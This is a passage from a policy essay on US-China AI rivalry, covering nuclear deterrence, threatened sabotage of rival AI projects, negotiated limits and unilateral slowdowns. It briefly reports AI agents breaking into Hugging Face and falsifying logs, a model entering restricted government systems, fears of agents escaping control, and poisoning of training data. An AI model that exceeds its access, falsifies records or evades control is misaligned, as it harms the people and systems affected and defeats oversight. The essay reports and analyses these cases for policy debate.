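A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. Fearon doubts that any AI could estimate the odds reliably, because it would have no real data to learn from. The defender could also make the strike harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If AI made it possible to track submarines in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and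 Lake Qinghai.

A perfect defence looks even harder. The attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also attack without missiles, by smuggling small bombs into the other country or releasing them from underwater drones near its ports. Fearon points out that smugglers already move huge volumes of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them.

He accepts that an AI able to control the minds of generals and leaders would defeat all these precautions, but he considers that fanciful. He also objects to arguments that assume AI could have any power the laws of physics allow. If such powers were coming, racing would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with them, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere.

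If Fearon is right, the military first-mover advantage between nuclear powers is limited. The country that reached AGI first might grow much richer and fight better with conventional weapons. It might seize disputed territory, and Fearon mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But it could not safely march on the rival's capital or dictate terms on matters the rival considered vital. The outcome of a confrontation between nuclear powers depends partly on which side will accept the greater risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may care more about the dispute. That weakens both Aschenbrenner's expectation of a decisive victory and the case for attacking a rival's AI programme to prevent one.

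The argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. They would have to rely on an ally's willingness to run nuclear risks for them, and AI might make that ally's promises more or less believable. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect anyone from the dangers that worry Fearon most, which are propaganda that destroys public trust and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

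Critics of this view focus on speed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that the technology behind intercontinental missiles arrived gradually, so rivals had time to protect their forces. If the United States had acquired a modern missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Weapons research at the speed Aschenbrenner expects could create a similar gap. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that attackers are held back today because they don't know where all the launchers and submarines are, and their missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy silos in time. Better AI could plausibly help with both.

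Fearon's partial answer is that an AI may design a weapon in an afternoon, but people or robots still have to build factories, produce the weapon and learn to use it, which gives the other side time to respond. He concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike at the margin, and that the rush to restore deterrence could be dangerous. His case is strongest for a country with many well-hidden weapons. A country with a small or exposed arsenal has more reason to worry and to start fixing its arsenal now.

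Even if deterrence would hold, leaders may not believe it. RAND ran an exercise about a race between American and Chinese projects, and its *Infinite Potential* reports that participants' views of the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered responses that could undermine stability. Rendall and colleagues also warn that unjustified fears of a first strike might still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Mueller therefore advises the leading country to avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces. That advice conflicts with the interests of American companies, which raise money by promising that AGI will change everything.

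### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A harsher way to offset a rival's progress is to threaten to wreck it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole possession of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt its training runs or, if necessary, physically destroy its data centres.

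AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains why rivals would sabotage a state's superintelligence project. If the state keeps control of the superintelligence, it could threaten its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whatever the state intends. Strengthening a power grid would do little about a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control, but sabotage could prevent anyone from building it.

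For the threat to deter, each state must be able to see when a rival's project is becoming dangerous and be able to disable it, and the rival must know this. The rival would then expect to lose its project if it rushed to build superintelligence, so it would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other dangerous users, and to stay competitive in AI so that none falls far behind.

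Some of this thinking also appears in *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers what the United States should do if China reaches AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that he recommends sabotage, preferably by cyberattack because that might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs are his last and most dangerous option. TechRadar asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Under MAIM it would be, because the threat is supposed to restrain both countries.

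### Why critics expect a hair trigger

Deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise, and AI progress may not provide one. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but superintelligence would probably emerge through many small improvements. Two papers by RAND researchers, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr), argue that neither country's intelligence about the other would be good enough to justify starting a war. Each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and might attack because of a rumour or a misread test result.

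*Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that Frelinger and Mueller also depend on intelligence, since they want a new centre to spot dangerous uses of AI. But a government that responds to a false warning by developing an unnecessary countermeasure has wasted money, whereas one that responds by bombing a data centre may have started a war with a nuclear power.

Mazarr also doubts that the attacks would work, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker may not need to hit that many. The largest AI projects rely on a few enormous sites, and destroying those could delay a training run even if hundreds of smaller ones survived. An attacker could also use easier methods, such as poisoning training data. Help Net Security describes research which found that the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt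 a language model stays nearly constant, however large the training set is. But a delay would give the victim time to disperse its computers, hide its work and prepare to retaliate, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly.

The threat could even encourage a sprint. If a country believed that it could finish a superintelligence before its rival noticed, and that the superintelligence would then protect it, it would have strong reason to hurry and to hide its work. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes the related criticism that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice, and so invites miscalculation.

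The threat of retaliation might not prevent sabotage either. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state losing the race might give up its own AI projects to destroy the leader's, much as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse than an attack on the same kind of target, and the rival might not believe such a threat. A secret attack is even harder to deter, because the attacker hopes nobody will know whom to punish. Explicit red lines help a little, but they also show an opponent how far it can safely go.

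A preventive attack might tempt the winner of the race as well as the loser. Mueller, citing the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, adds that a state that had reached AGI might attack its competitors to keep its advantage. China, however, might have no interest in attacking. It could let American companies do the expensive work, copy the results through espionage and concentrate on using AI. Destroying American laboratories would then be self-defeating.

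Mazarr also considers the comparison with MAD misleading. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on each side's readiness to strike first. Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that both invest in resilience so that they do not have to rely entirely on the promise.

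In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought a rival's project endangered their survival. They want to add measures that make those threats stabilising. Their argument is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger of sabotage, but it is a less persuasive reason to adopt MAIM as policy. A government can expect its rivals to consider sabotage, and prepare defences against it, without announcing that it will sabotage their projects.

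### Which measures look like preparation for attack

An offset can fail by frightening the rival into racing. Measures that protect ordinary life, such as keeping spare parts for power stations and stockpiling medical supplies, carry the least risk of this because they give a country almost no new ability to hurt anyone. A suspicious rival might still argue that a country which can withstand retaliation is freer to attack, but a stockpile of medicine is weak evidence that a country plans to do so.

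Protecting nuclear forces is similarly reassuring if a government hides them better or cuts their command systems off from outside networks. These steps make the forces more likely to survive without making them better at destroying the rival's. Building more missiles would do both, which would give the rival good reason to worry.

Hardened data centres are more ambiguous. Mueller is right that most measures to protect AI infrastructure add little offensive power, but *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing could read American hardening as preparation for a breakout. This would be especially likely if China relied on the threat of sabotage to keep the United States from racing ahead. A government planning a dash for superintelligence would protect its data centres first, so Chinese officials could see new defences as the start of one. Rideout and MAIM conflict for the same reason.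 Frelinger and Mueller want infrastructure that survives attack, while MAIM works only if some of it remains vulnerable, and Mueller says that a country can't maximise both protection and vulnerability.

A government could reduce the ambiguity by hardening power grids and hospitals along with its data centres, and by explaining what it was doing. It could also avoid building secret sites. Concealment protects a data centre from missiles, but it also hides what is being trained there, which a worried rival wants to know.

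Missile defence is worse. Interceptors don't threaten cities themselves, but a country with a good enough shield could launch a nuclear attack and expect to stop the few missiles its rival had left to retaliate with. The rival therefore has to treat the shield as part of a possible first strike, and it may respond long before the shield works. Fearon gives the example of Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. Russia's worries about American missile defence, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited it, seem to have contributed to the project. The United States now has to consider this new nuclear threat, even though its missile defence is only partial.

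The ability to sabotage data centres is the hardest offset to present as defensive, because it is a means of attack. A government might intend to use it only against a reckless superintelligence project, but the same hidden access to a rival's computers could disrupt the rival's economy or military on the first day of a war. If Chinese engineers discovered American malware in a data centre, they could not tell which purpose it had. The United States could hardly reassure them by revealing the details, because they would then remove the malware.

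Mueller singles out the ability to identify who is behind a cyberattack or sabotage as a capability that helps with almost all of these problems and gives a rival little to fear. It makes secret attacks riskier for the attacker, and it could stop a government from blaming its rival for a fire or failed training run that was an accident.

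## The case for negotiating mutual limits

Supporters of negotiation begin with cases in which both governments would gain from an agreement even if each thought the worst of the other. For example, if a Chinese hospital's computers failed and an American AI system seemed to be responsible, officials in Beijing could ask Washington whether it was an attack instead of spending days working it out themselves. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) makes the related point that people can misuse a powerful model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whichever country built it.

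Negotiating also suits a government that cannot tell what kind of rival it faces. An agreement may calm a rival that is building quickly out of fear. If the rival is instead determined to win, the government gives up little by making a modest agreement and can keep improving its own AI and defences. The rival's answers in the talks may also help officials work out what it wants.

A rival's answer to a proposal is informative only if a racing state and a frightened one would answer differently. Both would probably accept a hotline, so agreeing to one reveals very little. A proposal to cap the size of training runs, with inspectors in both countries' data centres, would be a better test, because a state bent on reaching superintelligence first would have to refuse or cheat. But the offers that could reveal most about a rival are also the riskiest to make, and a refusal would still be hard to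 interpret. A frightened state might refuse the cap too, if it was behind and thought the cap would keep it there, or if it took the inspectors for spies.

An offer of talks can arouse suspicion. Before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. After the summit, Trump told reporters that China's leaders "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

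### What two distrustful governments could agree on

The least demanding agreement is a promise to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side and find technical staff to run the system. A July 2026 incident shows why company reporting matters. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. OpenAI learned of this from Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Washington would not have known to warn Beijing.

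An incident channel requires little trust. A government could lie by calling an attack an accident, but the other side would be no worse off as long as it kept making its own checks. Secrecy is the greater difficulty, because a full report on how an AI agent escaped would also reveal what the agent could do. Triolo thinks whether the channel survived a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

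Shared safety research is more demanding because each side has to separate knowledge that makes AI safer from knowledge that makes it more powerful, and the two often overlap. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability, leaving out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would accept exchanges on testing methods and incident reports only if they were reciprocal. She says China would not agree to be "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

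Rules for military use of AI require each government to restrict its own forces without being able to see whether its rival does the same. In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. That promise is easy to keep whatever the other side does, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would like Britain, France and Russia to join the agreement, though he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

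Conventional weapons are harder to limit. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before their opponents. Requiring a person to approve every strike slows those decisions, so each side has a reason to drop the requirement if it suspects the other already has. Inspecting the weapons would not help much, because a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

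A more ambitious agreement would limit AI development itself. The two governments might cap the compute used to train a model, or restrict the use of AI systems to design their successors. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, wants mutual monitoring to ensure that neither country builds machines that improve themselves. Each side would have to allow checks on its data centres and be confident that it knew about all of the other's. Automated AI research may be harder to limit than training because it has no clear starting point. The leading American companies already use their best models to help train the next ones, so negotiators would have to decide how much of this to allow.

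A moratorium would stop work on superintelligence, but it would have to cover other countries as well, or they could use the pause to catch up. A joint project would put that work under shared control. The leading country would have to share its most valuable technology, and both governments would have to agree on what a superintelligence should do and who could give it orders.

### The Baruch Plan

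The United States once offered to put its most powerful technology under international control. In early 1946 a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a group of consultants how to prevent a nuclear arms race. David Lilienthal, who had run a large federal power company, led the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. They rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. The same uranium and many of the same plants could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would constantly have to guess what a government intended.

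The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. A government caught mining uranium for itself would be breaking the rules whatever its stated purpose, so nobody would need to guess its intentions. The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have some warning and plants of their own.

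Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

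Much of the disagreement was about who would take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm first and then rely on a closed dictatorship to let inspectors in. Baruch's penalties made agreement harder and added little protection, because nobody could have punished a great power without a war.

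In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have rejected any version of the plan. His refusal was still poor evidence of what he wanted the bomb for, because an aggressive state would have turned the plan down, but so might a frightened one that expected to remain at its rival's mercy for years.

A joint AI project would raise the same question of who should act first. China would probably want Washington to lift its chip restrictions before Beijing opened its data centres to inspectors, and Washington would want the inspections first. Ownership would also be harder to arrange. Uranium came from a small number of mines, but companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and a thief can copy a finished model. On the other hand, a country only a few months ahead in AI would have less to give up than the United States did in 1946, when it had a monopoly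 on the bomb.

### What the two governments did in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting stalled, partly because of the make-up of the delegations, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The two sides did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Neither the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit nor the Chinese Foreign Ministry's record of the main talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), mentions AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and said the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and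 other non-state groups. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue but gave no agenda, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. They had not begun by 21 July, when Reuters reported that they would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). A week before the visit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that even the September talks looked "entirely unlikely". Trump's advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate at all, and that week Trump called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax".

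The subject finally came up on 20 September, during trade talks in New York, when Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although Beijing has long wanted to renegotiate them, according to The Next Web's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gives AI a single sentence and leaves out the proposal.

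Beijing accepted the idea within days. After the summit of 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had adopted "Super Intelligence" as a term for AI. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept calling it an AI dialogue. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)).

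Bessent suggested that later talks could expand to cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). China's public summary of the September agreement did not include such testing, according to Mercer's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning.

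Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips. Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should never take major military actions autonomously.

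The Chinese record is much shorter. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication to guard against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither it nor any other written statement from the talks mentions a military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

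The military agreement therefore rests on one side's description of a conversation. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but competition would strain it because armed forces want AI partly for its speed. In September, US secretary of war Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

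The new dialogue may never have met as a separate body. The White House's September announcement referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests officials counted the New York talks as the first. Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, but neither he nor the Chinese government has described a separate session there. By early December the dialogue had produced no published threshold for reporting incidents, no shared testing method and no limit on what either country may build.

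### Objections to bargaining

Governments often keep agreements that no court or police force can make them keep, because breaking them would do more harm than good. Many American officials doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement with China, but no treaty between great powers can be enforced that way. Rivals that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each would notice cheating in time and could withdraw without being much worse off. An incident channel easily meets this condition. A cap on training meets it only if inspectors can find a secret project before it succeeds, and Aschenbrenner doubts they could. Offsetting would help by giving a country longer to discover the cheating and respond.

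Another worry is that the country behind will use talks to catch up. Trump has made this argument: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, while most published estimates put it at three to seven months. The risk of espionage is a good reason to keep model designs and training methods out of any exchange, but a weaker reason to refuse to exchange incident warnings, which need not include either.

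Chinese officials have the opposite concern, that the leading country will use an agreement to preserve its lead. They have some grounds for this, since Bessent has said that Washington can talk because it is ahead, and Greer has refused to discuss chips. A country that accepted limits on training while its rival kept restricting its access to chips would give up its best chance of catching up and get little in return.

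The form of an agreement determines whether it favours the leader or the follower. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China. If both countries stop all development for a year, the United States will still be six months ahead at the end. If they instead agree to a ceiling on capabilities slightly above the best American model, American companies will reach it and stop, Chinese companies will reach it some months later, and the lead will disappear. Even if both governments sincerely wanted restraint, they could argue for years over which form to adopt. They might compromise by combining a ceiling with continued chip controls, so that China would catch up slowly and both sides would have time to test the inspections.

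Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September result may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He believes cooperation is harder because China, though behind the United States, is near enough to think it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks for building confidence and understanding the risks. Several Chinese experts have similarly modest hopes. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommends narrow ones on shared risks, including joint exercises and a channel for incidents. McGuire's judgement has held up well so far, since the Shenzhen meeting added only one oral understanding to what the leaders had agreed in September.

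Experts disagree about whether a larger American lead would make China more willing to bargain. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks Beijing is becoming more open to an agreement as it appears to fall behind and grows more worried about losing control of AI. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security considers it a "huge leap" to assume that Beijing would seek an agreement, particularly while it sees itself at a disadvantage. Even if Chan is right, Trump sees less reason to make concessions the further ahead the United States is, so American interest in a deal may fall as Chinese interest rises.

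Other governments have a stake in the outcome but no part in the negotiations. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. Cai argues that AI governance cannot be restricted to a few technological powers, and China officially wants the United Nations to play the central role. More members would make an agreement fairer and harder for third countries to undermine, but slower to negotiate.

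Both governments are also poorly organised to carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither has a single institution with the ability to test models, authority over national security and access to top leaders. Each could create one without the other's permission. Washington could also require American companies to report serious incidents to it now, whether or not Beijing does the same.

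## The case for abstaining from the race

A government can also slow down without its rival's consent. It might keep developing AI but stop trying to reach AGI first. Or it might slow down only as far as its lead over the rival allows. A smaller power might stay out of frontier development and use AI that others build.

### Refusing to race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. It says supporters of racing overstate the benefits of winning and understate the danger.

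On the usual account, the winner of an AI race gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would prevent such dominance, winning justifies much less risk.

An AI that escaped human control would threaten every country. If two countries each ran a hurried project with an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one doing so would be 19 per cent. If one country dropped out, the risk to both would fall to 10 per cent, and it might fall further if the other no longer felt pressed to hurry.

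The last argument for abstaining is that when a country races, it draws its rival into the race. Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also see this danger in American policy towards China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the main reason given for racing, the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, is an equally good reason to seek an agreement that stops anyone from gaining one, or to deter a rival from trying. Supporters of racing therefore have to show that it would prevent a rival's dominance better than those alternatives, at an acceptable risk.

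This is a strong argument against racing, but a weaker one for holding back alone, because the rival may not cooperate. American officials might decide the prize was overstated while Chinese officials still believed in it, and Beijing would then see American restraint as an opportunity.

### What happened when the United States gave up biological weapons

The usual objection to abstaining is that a rival will exploit it, and something close to this happened with biological weapons. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had destroyed its stockpile by 1973.

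Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was less of a sacrifice than it looked. American commanders had never relied much on these weapons, which act slowly and depend on the weather, and nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, also argued that the American programme was pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy, and that ending it would slow the spread of a technology that threatened the United States more than it helped.

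In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had worked on biological weapons for decades, then greatly expanded its programme in secret. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

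The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty it had helped to write, and for years nobody could prove it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement ending the American program was a cover for continued work. The case therefore counts against the simple claim that rivals build weapons only because they see the other side building them.

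Still, the United States lost little. It gave up the option of retaliating in kind, and it was poorly prepared for some of the strains that Soviet scientists were developing. But it kept its nuclear deterrent, and the Soviet Union never used its germ weapons to win a concession, which would have been hard to do while denying that it had them. The United States also rid itself of the risk of an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk and helped establish a rule that most countries have followed.

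The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Germ weapons had no commercial use, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI may also give up economic growth. An advance in anthrax did not speed up the next one, but an AI lead might grow by itself if each model helped to build its successor. A country can develop vaccines without building germ weapons, but it may need a very capable model to find the flaws in its own software before a rival does. Most importantly, Nixon could risk being wrong about the Soviet Union because he still had nuclear weapons. A country that gives up the race for AGI has the same protection only if its nuclear forces would survive a rival's superintelligence.

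Meselson's point about copying does apply to AI. Chinese companies learn from American work, so an American slowdown would slow them too, at least somewhat.

### Slowing down as far as the lead allows

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a slowdown that does not depend on a rival's good faith. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its next generation. The second is the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

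He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can now learn a great deal from models about what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposes a three-step plan that would let companies keep training models. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step alone, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that it lets others check on the company without slowing it down. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require Washington to exempt them from antitrust law. Third, the democracies would seek agreements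 with China and other authoritarian governments. The most ambitious agreement he considers possible is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which he compares to the treaties that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

Amodei argues that if American companies slowed down without China by more than their current lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a serious national security risk. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he therefore combines the slowdown with restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants measures against smuggling, remote use of data centres and model theft, and believes these could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

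The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises the essay for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible, because a longer lead would give American companies more time to work on safety. The timing is more difficult, because Amodei expects a serious danger within a year, but chip controls may take several years to have their full effect. The first part of any slowdown would therefore have to use up some of today's short lead.

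The combination is also hard to present as restraint. Beijing called the essay fearmongering, while Trump called efforts to slow AI a conspiracy that could help China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington kept restricting China's access to chips, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. Amodei's rule also offers little to China, which has no lead to give up. If both governments followed the rule, only the United States could slow down, and it would have to speed up again once China drew close.

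### How much lead there is to spend

Amodei's rule allows a longer slowdown if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. The companies distill American models, copy proven methods, and buy training materials after the price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies could not do these things.

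The longer figure comes mainly from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation then cuts that lead by about half.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead American laboratories would lose by slowing down. Their sixteenfold advantage in compute amounts to four doublings, each worth a little over three months. If they gave up half of the compute they use for development, they would lose about three months of their lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose about six and a half months, or roughly the whole lead, unless they also made their work harder to copy. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restricting compute would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

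Delaying the release of finished models would sacrifice less of the American lead than slowing their development. If American companies tested each model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. But the delay would not slow progress inside American laboratories, where the companies' own AI agents might already be escaping control.

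Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and workers. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. If five companies shared the American total equally, each would have less than twice as much as a pooled Chinese project. Export controls might also fail during the slowdown, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind.

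Some safety measures cost so little that they barely reduce a country's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that thorough safety testing would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a frontier model, after allowing for staff time and delay. A government can require such testing whatever it believes about its rival.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a more serious criticism of Amodei's approach. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. If so, even a 14-month lead is far too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United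 States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. It would take the risk of pausing first, but would not have to hold back indefinitely while China raced.

### The training delay of November 2026

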